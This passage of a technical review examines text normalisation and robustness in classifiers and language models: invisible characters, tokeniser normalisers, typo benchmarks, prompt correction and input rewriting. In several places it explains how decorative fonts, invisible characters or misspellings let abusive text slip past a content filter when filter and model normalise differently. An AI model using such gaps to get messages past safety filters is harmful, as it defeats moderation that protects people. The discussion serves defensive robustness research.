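On the 98 texts from the session, the normaliser raised the average score of the five classifiers from 39.52 to 41.32, and the score of the classifier trained on all rounds from 42.69 to 44.32. If these scores are percentages of correct answers, the second gain is fewer than two texts, which is too few to show a reliable improvement.

Bitton and colleagues attribute the small gain to the many texts that resembled typing errors and keyboard look-alikes, for which the normaliser has no working rule. They are probably right, but missing rules are also the main weakness of any list of rules, because people who can read the list will use what it leaves out. The paper's own figures do not support its claim that the normaliser gives "sufficient robustness gains" against adaptive adversaries.

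The test did not score unaltered versions of the 98 texts, so part of the low baseline may come from texts that were difficult to classify in any spelling. The results also combine both halves of the session, so they do not show how much the normaliser helps against people who have not seen its code, who are presumably the majority in practice.

The paper also compares normalisation to sanitising inputs, a standard measure in computer security. For example, a website might neutralise characters typed into a form that its database would otherwise treat as part of a command. The comparison fits invisible characters well. But engineers can use a database language's exact grammar to work out every character that needs attention, while a neural classifier has no such grammar, so they can only write rules for alterations they have seen or imagined. Robust encodings come closer to the guarantee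 that sanitising offers a database, but only for a fixed list of permitted misspellings.

### Why invisible characters did not affect BERT

In the language inference experiment, invisible characters reduced four of the five models to roughly the accuracy of guessing, which is about 33 with three possible answers. BERT, however, scored 53.80 with and without them. Its scores on the other two test sets, 44.80 and 44.00, were also unchanged. Bitton and colleagues do not discuss this result.

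BERT's tokeniser almost certainly removes the characters itself. *Components*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's tokenizers library, lists a "BertNormalizer" that reproduces the original BERT's cleaning step, which deletes control characters by default. The library's source code treats Unicode's "format" category, which includes the usual zero-width characters, as control characters. BERT would then have received the same text with or without the alterations, which would explain the identical scores on 3,200 examples. This is slightly uncertain because the code is from a later version of the library than the 2022 experiment could have used.

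Other built-in cleaning may explain a second pattern in the scores. These are the results on the first test set:

| Model | Clean text | Invisible characters | Decorative fonts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 53.80 | 53.80 | 36.40 |
| ALBERT | 63.00 | 31.90 | 62.30 |
| T5 | 58.90 | 34.30 | 50.10 |
| RoBERTa | 62.10 | 35.50 | 40.00 |
| DeBERTa | 65.00 | 36.20 | 39.10 |

ALBERT and T5 use SentencePiece, a tokenisation program from Google. SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule* explains that the program applies a variant of NFKC by default. NFKC turns most decorative letters into plain ones. ALBERT lost almost nothing to decorative fonts, but T5 lost almost 9 points, so NFKC alone cannot explain the results. ALBERT's tokeniser usually also lowercases its input and strips accents, which may have removed what NFKC left. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, whose byte-level tokenisers do no such cleaning,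 both lost more than 20 points.

The comparison is not controlled, because the models differ in much more than their tokenisers, but it agrees with the experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues, which held the other differences nearly constant. The comparison also means that the benefit of an external normaliser depends on what the tokeniser already does. Removing invisible characters raised RoBERTa's score by 26.3 points and BERT's by 0.2.

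### What current tokenisers do to their input

Tokenisers have no common standard for normalisation. Hugging Face describes the normaliser as an optional component, and developers can choose NFC, NFKC, lowercasing, accent removal or their own replacements, in any order. Three arrangements are common:

| Kind of tokeniser | Default treatment of the text |
|---|---|
| BERT's original design | Deletes control characters; the lowercase version also removes capitals and accents |
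| SentencePiece | Applies a variant of NFKC with extra rules for spaces |
| Byte-level, as in GPT-2 | Can represent any input as bytes, so needs no normaliser |

Each arrangement has a drawback. BERT's lowercase version cannot distinguish "résumé" from "resume", and SentencePiece's default rule turns "10³" into "103" before the model receives it. A byte-level tokeniser loses no information, but it gives the composed and decomposed forms of "é" different tokens, much as GPT-4's tokeniser does with the variants of "strawberry". Applying NFC first is therefore still useful, especially for rare accented words.

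Because the normaliser is optional, a tokeniser's type doesn't reliably indicate whether or how it normalises text. SentencePiece stores its normalisation rule in the model file, where developers can replace the default. Someone who wants to add a normaliser should therefore read the particular tokeniser's settings, or run a few altered strings through it and look at the tokens.

### Giving the filter and the model the same text

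Many systems now use a filter to check each message for abuse or other forbidden content, and a larger model to answer the messages that pass. If the two models normalise text differently, the larger model receives a different text from the one the filter approved.

If a message contains decorative letters and only the larger model's tokeniser applies NFKC, the filter receives rare symbols and may not flag them, while the model receives plain words. If only the filter applies NFKC, it checks "103" while the model processes "10³". Security engineers have a general rule of converting an input to its standard form before checking it. For a language model, this means normalising each message once, on entry to the system, and passing the result to both the filter and the model.

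Bitton and colleagues built their normaliser into the classifier as its first step, so every program that uses the classifier gets the same treatment. This is convenient for a single model, but in a system with two, the developer would have to move the normaliser in front of both. The tokenisers will still apply their own rules afterwards, though applying NFC or NFKC a second time changes nothing. If one tokeniser uses NFKC and the other uses no normaliser, the two models will process different text unless the shared step also applies NFKC. Making the text consistent in this way removes superscripts for both models, although the larger model would have lost them anyway if its tokeniser is the one that uses NFKC.

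A program that combines instructions, retrieved documents and a user's message should normalise the finished prompt, not just its parts. The Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalised strings can produce an unnormalised one. If the first ends in "a" and the second begins with a combining circumflex, the result contains a decomposed "â", which NFC would have merged into one character. Any part of a normalised string is also normalised, so a filter can split a long normalised document and examine it in pieces.

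The filter and the model should also use the same version of Unicode. The standard guarantees that existing characters will always normalise the same way, but each new version can add characters, and older software lacks the data to handle them. The Unicode 17.0 and 18.0 editions of the normalisation annex are dated about a year apart, so a component that nobody updates will soon be out of date.

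Human moderators need the original text because NFKC cannot be reversed, and a moderator who reads only the normalised text cannot tell whether the writer disguised an insult or typed it openly. Tokenisers in the Hugging Face library record which original characters each token came from, so a filter built on them can classify the normalised text and still highlight the right passage in the original message.

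## Typing errors in prompts to large language models

Large language models are trained on huge amounts of web text, including its typing errors. A model trained on thousands of examples of "tomorow" may not need the spelling corrected. Translation offers some support for this, since Peters and Martins estimated that swapped letters would harm GPT-3.5's translations only a small fraction as much as those of an older system. That result may not carry over to questions, mathematics problems and instructions, where a single word can decide the answer.

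In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced MulTypo, a program that adds typing errors to text in 12 languages. They used it to test 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. They measured how much the errors reduced the models' performance but did not try to correct the errors.

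### How MulTypo imitates a typist

MulTypo first works out how many errors to add. At a rate of 10%, it adds one for every ten words. It picks each word w with probability

P(w) = √|w| / Σ √|w′|

where |w| is the number of letters in w and the sum runs over all words in the text. A nine-letter word is therefore 1.5 times as likely to be hit as a four-letter word. The program then halves that word's weight so that the errors spread out. Within a word it favours later positions and never touches the first letter, because typists seldom get that one wrong.

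MulTypo creates each error by replacing a letter with its left or right neighbour on that language's keyboard, adding a letter, dropping one, or swapping two adjacent letters. It swaps letters only if different hands type them, since such slips usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other.

Zhao and colleagues showed people some sentences with errors from MulTypo and others with errors from a random method that ignores keyboard layout. On average, English participants found 10 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, and fewer than 5 of the 15 random ones. Participants found MulTypo's sentences natural significantly more often in every language except Arabic.

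The test is mild in that MulTypo doesn't alter numbers, whether written as digits or as words, but its typo rates are harsh. They were 10%, 40% and 70%, whereas Michel counted about 2 misspellings per 100 words in Reddit posts. Of the three rates, only 10% is close to what a careless typist would produce.

### Losses by task and language

Typing errors affected natural language inference least, and Qwen's scores on it hardly changed when 10% of the words had errors. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, Qwen fell from over 50 to about 45 at the same error rate. On the school mathematics problems of MGSM, it fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at an error rate of 70%. These scores are averages over three model sizes and several languages. The mathematics scores may be low partly because Zhao and colleagues cut off each answer at 200 tokens, which leaves little room for working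 through the problem.

When Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in 10% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B lost 28 points on school mathematics but only 8 on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Their explanation is that a passage often repeats or implies the meaning of a damaged word, while a mathematics problem usually gives each quantity once. *Adv-BERT* had found a similar effect in sentiment analysis, where an error did the most harm in the most informative word.

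The effect of typos also varied by language. At a typo rate of 10%, Gemma's score fell by a relative 1.5% in German, 2.8% in French, about 10% in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali, and 11.9% in Russian, while its English score rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are more robust in languages that use the Latin script and have plenty of training data. That fits most of their results, although Qwen lost less in Russian (4.7%) than in English (5.6%). A corrector would help most in languages such as Bengali, but good correctors are also harder to build for those languages because text is scarce.

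In Japanese, one wrong key can change several characters, because most people type in Latin letters that software converts into Japanese characters. Typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" ("participation"), for example, produces a meaningless string. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) simulated such slips for 11 open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 60.9%. It fell by 4.7 points when they swapped keystrokes and by 6.7 points when they replaced them.

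Choosing the wrong word among several that sound alike lowered scores by only 0.4 points. One model still answered a question about game consoles correctly after "currently" became "original sin". Full-width letters and digits, which NFKC would convert to ordinary ones, did not measurably lower scores. To fix the errors that did, a corrector would have to work out which keys the writer meant to press, and comparing the spelling of words would not be enough.

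### Larger models

Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that size does not guarantee robustness. Their own results are more favourable to large models. This table gives the relative loss at an error rate of 10%, averaged over all tasks, with the loss in points worked out from their figures:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
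| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

As Gemma and OLMo models get larger, they lose a steadily smaller share of their score to typing errors, but Qwen models do not. The number of points lost shows no clear trend with size in any family, and large models lose about as many points as small ones, but from a higher score.

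Both measures make small models look more robust than they are, because some of a weak model's correct answers on multiple-choice questions are lucky guesses, and typing errors don't make a guess less likely to be right. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) avoids most of this problem by testing each model only on examples that it gets right on clean text. With errors in up to 16 tokens, the larger models lost less accuracy than the smaller ones. Larger models therefore do seem to be more robust to typing errors, though the Qwen results show that this is not always true.

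Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores but left them about as sensitive to typing errors, and sometimes more so. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not narrow the gap in scores between clean and noisy input either, but those examples also contained errors.

### Realistic errors and random ones

If models have learned to cope with common typing errors from their training data, realistic errors should hurt less than random ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, and added real errors from Wikipedia's edit histories as a third kind. These are the scores on school mathematics:

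| Error rate | Random errors | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

Random errors did the most harm at every rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training data already contained errors like MulTypo's. This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain the Wikipedia results. The Wikipedia errors came from real people, yet at a 70% error rate they did nearly as much damage as random errors and far more than MulTypo's. Some of the Wikipedia edits replaced a word with one of a different meaning, which may account for part of the difference.

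MulTypo spares numbers, which could also matter. The paper does not make clear whether the random method did the same. If it did not, some of the random errors changed the problem itself, and exposure to typing errors would not have helped the model answer correctly. On natural language inference, where numbers matter less, the three kinds of error gave similar scores.

### GPT-5 and DeepSeek

Two studies from 2026 included much larger commercial models, with rather different results. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used MulTypo on GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small open models. They also rewrote the questions in the style of beginners in English with eight different native languages, changing grammar and word choice but adding no typing errors. These are the accuracies on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

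| Model | Clean | 10% errors | 40% errors | 70% errors | Beginners' English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 83.9% | 80.8% | 68.8–73.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% | 65.8–69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 68.6% | 65.6% | 62.6% | 55.3–58.8% |

GPT-5.2 lost 0.8 points at an error rate of 10%. If the loss is proportional to the error rate, it would be about 0.2 points at the rate Michel found on Reddit. A perfect corrector could gain no more than that, and an imperfect one could easily cancel that gain through over-normalisation.

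The beginners' English reduced performance far more than the worst typing errors did. A normaliser that corrected only spelling would not recover this larger loss. A language model that rewrote the whole question might recover some of it, but the simplified wording may have removed technical terms that rewriting could not restore.

GPT-5.2 was less robust when the errors were in the instructions. On IFEval, which automatically checks whether answers obey instructions, its score fell from 78.4% to 52.9% at an error rate of 70%. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because if an instruction demands a particular word and an error changes that word, the checker presumably still checks for the original.

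Zhu and colleagues found bigger losses for GPT-5.4, with errors in only 10% of the words. Their scores are averages over tests of reading, physical common sense, sentence completion and mathematics:

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
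| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

The two studies use different tasks and treat numbers differently. Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers were the main cause of failure on the mathematics problems. A mistyped number usually looks like any other number, so these failures reflect lost information more than a weakness of the model.

Reasoning at length made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to typing errors. The three reasoning models in the Japanese test also lost more than average, although Mibayashi and Ohshima capped the models' output at 1,024 tokens, which may have stopped some of them before they reached an answer. Reasoning cannot recover a number that is no longer in the prompt, but that does not explain why it would increase sensitivity.

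The exact sizes of these losses are somewhat uncertain. When 10% of the words contained neighbouring-key errors, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 18 points in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, by 5 in a second and by 38 in a third. The samples differed, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide range.

### Correcting the prompt before answering

A language model can act as its own normaliser. It first receives the prompt with a request to correct it, and then answers the corrected version. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, compared this with asking for the correction and the answer in a single step. GPT-3.5 answered arithmetic questions whose words contained scrambled or wrong letters:

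| Test | Clean | With errors | Corrected first | Corrected while answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq, one-equation problems | 95.7% | 89.2% | 94.7% | 83.7% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 75.7% | 69.1% | 73.8% | 69.1% |
| AQUA, harder multiple-choice problems | 74.0% | 57.9% | 61.0% | 53.2% |

Correcting typing errors before solving the problem recovered 85% of the lost performance on the easiest problems, 71% on GSM8K and 19% on AQUA. Correcting and solving in a single prompt never helped with these errors, and on two of the tests it was worse than no correction. Mu and colleagues think the two tasks compete when they share a prompt.

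The conditions favoured the corrector. GPT-4o created the errors and was instructed to keep each question understandable and its answer unchanged. It also wrote the correction instructions, based on pairs of clean and damaged questions with the same kind of error. In ordinary use, the kinds of error would not be known in advance.

Stronger models had less to gain. On AQUA, the same errors lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.4 points, o1-mini's by 2.8 and o3-mini's by 0.8. The full method, which adds a tailored instruction for answering the corrected question, then raised GPT-4o's score by 2.4 points and o1-mini's by 2.0 but lowered o3-mini's by 0.4. The test has 254 questions, so each accounts for 0.4 points and the largest of these changes is equivalent to seven questions.

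A dictionary-based spell checker also raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in five of six comparisons, but on SingleEq with scrambled letters it lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 86.4%. Mu and colleagues attribute the drop to the checker's lack of context, which lets it replace a key word in the problem with an unrelated one.

Zhu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They report that spell checking, self-correction and correction by a stronger model all failed to restore accuracy consistently. They argue that a typing error both changes the tokens and diverts the model's attention to the fragments. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the embeddings of the misspelled words with clean ones recovered 56% of the accuracy lost on mathematics. Restoring only the attention pattern lowered accuracy further, while restoring both recovered 71%. Results for the other models were less consistent. Zhu and colleagues conclude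 that correctors fail because each repairs only one of these two effects.

This does not really explain why a corrector that works on the text would fail. If the corrector restores every word, the model receives the original prompt, so the errors cannot affect its tokens or attention. A corrector that does not restore accuracy must therefore have left some words wrong or introduced new mistakes. The corrector that Zhu and colleagues built themselves restored only about two thirds of the misspelled words. They also introduced errors into numbers, which Mu and colleagues had protected, and doing so may be the main reason the two studies disagree.

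### What correction costs and what it can spoil

The full method of Mu and colleagues used between 1.7 and 3.0 times as many tokens per question as asking directly. This includes the tokens used to write the instructions, which happened once and was averaged over only 254 questions. Based on their figures for misspelled questions, the method would use about 795 tokens per question without counting that step, compared with 628 for asking directly, an increase of 27%. The percentage increase would be larger for long prompts with short answers, because a model correcting a 20-page document has to rewrite all 20 pages before it can answer a question about them.

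Correcting a prompt can damage names, code or numbers. If a programmer asks why a program does not recognise the command "lenght", a corrector that changes the word to "length" removes the mistake the programmer is looking for. The same would happen to a request to proofread a letter. In both cases the task depends on the misspelling, so the first condition for successful normalisation fails. No published experiment appears to have counted how often correcting prompts does such damage, but some idea of the scale comes from the GitHub test of spelling correctors, where one recogniser made more than three wrong changes for every real error.

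Ambiguous misspellings are another risk. For example, someone who types "What should I do if a ber chases me?" may mean "bear" or "bee". If a separate normaliser picks the wrong word, the model gives confident advice about the wrong animal. A model that receives the original question can ask which one the writer meant.

According to *Jais 3* (2026), the developers of an Arabic-centred language model built 10,000 prompts with ambiguous misspellings to teach the model to ask when a guess could mislead. Half of the candidate prompts were in English and half in Arabic. The developers did not use this data in the final training run, so it is unknown whether it would have worked. They did include other questions with misspellings, a form of noise training.

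### Models that read bytes

Models that read bytes, such as ByT5, on which ÚFAL is based, can also reduce the damage from fragmented words. The byte model that Altıntaş and colleagues tested handled English spelling and grammar errors well but had almost no advantage on a broader mix of noise. Reading bytes makes "ber" look similar to "bear", but it doesn't determine what the writer meant.

The price is longer sequences. Buaphet and colleagues counted how many units an average word takes up in ByT5 and in the subword tokeniser of Gemma 3:

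| Language | ByT5 | Gemma 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Korean | 9.6 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Japanese | 5.1 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Thai | 9.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

Standard attention compares every unit with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the input length. It would be about 7 times as much in English and 42 times as much in Thai. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer reduces this computation by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. Small networks process the individual bytes, and the largest part of the model runs only once per patch.

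Users of a commercial model cannot change how it tokenises text, but they could first normalise their prompts with a small byte-based model, as ÚFAL did for tweets. Only the small model would then have to process the longer byte sequences. ÚFAL's results suggest that this is more promising for English than for Thai or Korean.

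## Rewriting inputs with a language model before classification

Correcting spelling, capitals and encoding does not change a writer's phrasing. A classifier trained on product reviews may still misjudge a correctly spelled film review, because critics and shoppers praise things in different words. A language model can rewrite the whole input in the style of the training data, changing vocabulary, sentence structure and register as well as correcting misspellings. This is the broadest form of normalisation and the most likely to change the text's meaning.

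O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, tested it on three kinds of short-text classification. Their rewriter was Stable Beluga 2, a model with 7 billion parameters based on Meta's Llama 2. They trained BERT and T5 on one data set per task, and gave a third task model, the 7-billion-parameter language model Falcon, 16 labelled examples from it in the prompt. They then tested all three on data sets that suited them less well:

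| Task | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon product reviews | SST-5 (film reviews), SemEval (tweets), DynaSent |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments, readers' comments on news articles | AdvCivil (an adversarial version of Civil Comments), ToxiGen, Implicit Hate |
| News topic | AG News | The AG News test items, which GPT-3.5 had turned into social media posts |

### Two prompts and an average

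The simpler of their two prompts is an instruction to paraphrase the input. The other, called in-context rewriting, contains 16 training texts without their labels, followed by an instruction to paraphrase the input "as if it was one of the examples", changing details if necessary. The rewriter infers the training style from the examples, so nobody has to describe it. Someone who uses another company's classifier may not have any of its training texts, and could then use only the simpler prompt.

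The rewriter produces four versions of each input, with some randomness so that they differ. BERT then classifies the original and all four rewrites, and the system averages the probabilities:

p̄(y) = (1/5) · [ p(y | x) + Σᵢ p(y | gᵢ(x)) ]

Here p(y | x) is the probability that BERT gives to label y for the original text x, and g₁(x) to g₄(x) are the rewrites. The predicted label is the one with the highest average probability. Averaging limits the influence of any single bad rewrite, and the original text keeps a fifth of the weight.

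In this invented example, a critic praises a film by twisting a common complaint. Both the texts and the probabilities are made up:

| Version | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "You'll want your two hours back, to watch it again." | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| "Loved it, watched it twice." | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| "You will want those two hours back to see it again." | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
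| "Great movie, will definitely watch again." | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| "I want my two hours back so I can see it again." | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

BERT would have classified the original as negative, but the average over the five versions is positive. A majority vote, which O'Brien and colleagues used for the other two task models, would have been negative, because three of the five versions lean negative. Averaging gives more weight to the two versions on which the classifier is confident.

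### Gains on shifted and ordinary data

These are BERT's accuracies:

| | Sentiment | Toxicity | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted data, unchanged | 52.05% | 53.88% | 88.57% |
| Shifted data, paraphrased | 55.24% | 64.67% | 88.97% |
| Shifted data, in-context rewriting | 57.17% | 61.06% | 89.72% |
| Data like the training set, unchanged | 90.38% | 88.46% | 94.43% |
| Data like the training set, paraphrased | 90.54% | 90.58% | 93.72% |
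| Data like the training set, in-context rewriting | 90.85% | 91.45% | 93.53% |

O'Brien and colleagues found that plain paraphrasing improved results on shifted data by an average of 4.8 points, and in-context rewriting by 4.5. They still call in-context rewriting the best method overall, and it did best on two of the three tasks. Larger task models benefited less. In-context rewriting raised T5's score by 2.7 points and lowered Falcon's by 0.7.

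The news test isolates style best, because the posts and the original articles report the same events. The change of style lowered BERT's accuracy by 5.9 points, and in-context rewriting recovered 1.2 of them, about a fifth. Rewriting also lowered accuracy on ordinary news by 0.9 points, so rewriting every item would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 44% of the items were posts. In sentiment analysis, BERT dropped 38 points, and rewriting recovered 5. Some of that drop may come from annotators who drew the line between neutral and positive in different places, which is a concept shift that rewriting can't undo.

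The rewrites were only slightly closer to the training data than the original text. O'Brien and colleagues compared the average embeddings of SST-5 film reviews and Amazon reviews, using a similarity score where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. In-context rewriting raised the score from 0.3285 to 0.3445. Part of the gain may therefore come from averaging over several wordings. Averaging alone is not enough, though, since translating the text into German and back, again with four versions, raised BERT's sentiment accuracy by only 0.4 points.

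### Rewriting only the uncertain inputs

Four rewrites per input are expensive, and they change nothing if BERT gives every version the same label. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also tried rewriting an input only when BERT was unsure about it. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p(y | x) · log p(y | x)

With natural logarithms and three labels, entropy ranges from 0, when one label has all the probability, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely. The original film review above has an entropy of 1.03, so it would probably be rewritten. A review with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.15 and would probably stay unchanged. The researchers chose the threshold using labelled data similar to the training set, so they needed no labels for the shifted data.

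| Task | Inputs rewritten | Gain from rewriting all inputs | Gain with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 56.5% | 5.1 points | 4.3 points |
| Toxicity | 66.5% | 7.2 points | 4.5 points |
| News topic | 3.8% | 1.2 points | about half |

The rule avoided 58% of the rewriting on average. It cannot help when the classifier is confidently wrong, which is common on unfamiliar data. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) reports a related weakness in image classifiers. Entropy ranked correct predictions above incorrect ones well overall, but did no better than chance on the errors the paper classes as reducible.

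### Where the toxicity gain came from

Almost all of the gain in toxicity detection came from one data set, AdvCivil, where in-context rewriting raised BERT's accuracy from about 30% to 52%. Accuracy fell by about a point on ToxiGen and rose by about a point on Implicit Hate.

AdvCivil's comments are full of misspellings, such as "stuppid", "idiiot" and "poinyt" in the samples printed in *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation* (Song, Ojo and Curry, 2026). Much of the apparent gain from matching style may therefore come from correcting spelling. This would also explain why translation into German and back, which tends to remove misspellings, raised BERT's average toxicity score to 62.1%, slightly more than in-context rewriting did. Neither team tried a spelling corrector, which would have needed less computation.

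### Adapting the classifier instead

Standard test-time adaptation leaves the text unchanged and adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the entropy of its predictions. (The abbreviation TTA is used both for this and for test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered inputs.) *WISE-ATTA* (2026) explains that lowering entropy should help because many shifts make a model less confident without changing the label it ranks highest. Most such methods learn only from confident predictions, which is the opposite of rewriting only uncertain inputs.

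Lowering the entropy can reinforce the model's errors. If the model classifies an insult as harmless, the update makes it more confident in that label, and the new parameters affect how it classifies every later message.

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *STAF*, designed a method to limit this accumulation of errors. They tested it on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which had to detect toxic comments in Civil Comments. They also made five noisy versions of the test data, with keyboard slips, scanning errors, misspellings, synonyms and back-translation. STAF processes incoming comments in four steps:

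- It computes the normal prediction p and five further predictions p̂ᵢ, for which it randomly switches off between 10% and 50% of the values that represent the comment inside the model.
- It adjusts a small set of scaling parameters in the network so that the five predictions agree better with the normal one.
- It averages the model's prediction with stored predictions for the six most similar recent comments.
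- It resets a random share of the adjusted parameters to their original values. The share is about 10%, and more if the last update changed the prediction a lot.

The second step minimises

L = (1/5) Σᵢ ½ · [ KL(p‖p̂ᵢ) + KL(p̂ᵢ‖p) ]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This rewards stable predictions, whereas entropy minimisation rewards confident ones.

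Xiong and colleagues compared STAF with TENT, the best-known form of entropy minimisation, and with pseudo-labelling, which trains the model on its own most likely labels. The unadapted model was about 90% accurate, and these are the changes in points:

| Method | Each kind of noise separately | One kind after another | Mixed noise, round 1 | Mixed noise, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | +2.09 | −0.37 | +2.33 | −0.96 |
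| TENT | +2.10 | −0.38 | +2.35 | −0.98 |
| STAF | +2.18 | +1.94 | +2.48 | +1.87 |

The older methods nearly matched STAF when they adapted to each kind of noise separately, but did worse than no adaptation when they ran continuously. Other work reports the same problem. In *CTTA-T* (2025), which adapts text models to a series of changing tasks, all the earlier methods deteriorated over time. *CAMA* (2026) describes how entropy minimisation in image classifiers can reinforce a bias until the predictions collapse.

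STAF's gains do not show that it repairs noise. The noise lowered the unadapted model's accuracy by at most 1.1 points, and STAF raised accuracy by 2.6 points on the comments without added noise, more than on four of the five noisy versions. Xiong and colleagues report only accuracy, so if most comments are harmless, part of the gain could come from flagging fewer comments.

No study appears to have compared rewriting and adaptation on the same shifted text, but they differ in practical ways:

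| | Rewriting the input | Test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model's weights | Not needed | Needed |
| Added time per input | 2.2 to 5.6 seconds | About 0.01 seconds |
| Reversibility | Each input is separate, so one can simply use the original text | One can restore the old parameters, but must rerun earlier inputs |
| Inspection | Anyone can read the rewrites | The changes are numbers inside the network |

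The rewriting times come from Song and colleagues, who generated four rewrites with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the adaptation time comes from *CTTA-T*. The hardware and tasks differed, but the gap of more than a hundredfold is too large for those differences to matter much. Rewriting could be made faster by generating only two rewrites, since O'Brien and colleagues found little further gain beyond that.

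Adaptation also makes each decision depend on earlier messages. If someone appeals the removal of a comment, the adapted classifier may no longer classify it the same way. Rewriting can also produce different results by chance, but a moderator can save the rewrites and see what text the classifier received.

### When a rewrite changes the label

A rewriter might erase the writer's dialect, make an abusive message polite, or remove the "may" from a cautious claim. Averaging doesn't protect against a change that all the rewrites share. Suppose a classifier gives an insult a 95% probability of being toxic and gives each of four politer rewrites 35%. The average is 47%, so the message passes. The uncertainty rule would probably prevent this error, because the classifier was confident about the original, but it would not help with a veiled insult that the classifier may be unsure about.

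General measures of meaning preservation look reassuring. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), two language models judged Claude's paraphrases of 250 collections of tweets. One found that 97.6% kept the meaning, and the other 92.0%. But a text can keep its general meaning and still lose the property that a classifier is looking for:

- **Toxicity.** *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes the making of a data set of hateful messages and polite rewrites. The researchers kept a rewrite only if a language model judged that it preserved the content. Such a check is meant to pass texts that are no longer toxic.
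- **Sentiment.** *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) found many paraphrases that scored high on similarity although their sentiment had shifted. In one case, a sentiment analyser scored the original as 0.58 negative and 0.01 positive, and the paraphrase as 0.08 negative and 0.21 positive.
- **Certainty.** *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that language models distorted how certain a text sounded when they paraphrased or simplified medical reports, while similarity scores stayed high.

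Accuracy on the task is a better test, since a changed label counts as an error, but it can hide harm to one class. Across all the shifted toxicity data, O'Brien and colleagues found that only non-toxic comments benefited from rewriting. Implicit Hate supplies 95% of those non-toxic comments, so the pattern may not hold for each dataset. On AdvCivil, the gain was too large to have come from non-toxic comments alone. On ordinary Civil Comments, rewriting raised BERT's accuracy from 88.5% to 91.5%, but 92.0% of the comments are non-toxic, so labelling every comment non-toxic would have been more accurate. A rewriter that only made comments more polite could therefore produce the same gain.

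### Telling the rewriter what to keep

Song and colleagues replaced the permission to change details with a list of things to preserve. For sentiment, the rewriter had to keep the opinion, its strength and its target. For toxicity, it had to copy every abusive expression exactly and change only the surrounding style. These are BERT's accuracies on the shifted data, with GPT-4o as the rewriter:

| Data set | Unchanged | In-context rewriting | Rewriting with constraints |
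|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 68.47% | 72.48% | 74.53% |
| DynaSent | 42.71% | 43.10% | 58.29% |
| SemEval | 44.97% | 38.87% | 54.78% |
| ToxiGen | 66.74% | 58.37% | 67.16% |
| AdvCivil | 30.46% | 42.11% | 76.94% |
| Implicit Hate | 64.33% | 60.53% | 62.67% |
| News posts | 87.80% | 91.10% | 91.50% |

Even with a stronger rewriter, the original prompt lowered accuracy on three of the seven sets, while the constraints raised it on six. Even without AdvCivil, the constraints gained an average of 5.7 points, while in-context rewriting lost 1.8. With Stable Beluga 2 as the rewriter, however, the constraints barely changed BERT's sentiment accuracy (55.9%, against 56.2% for in-context rewriting).

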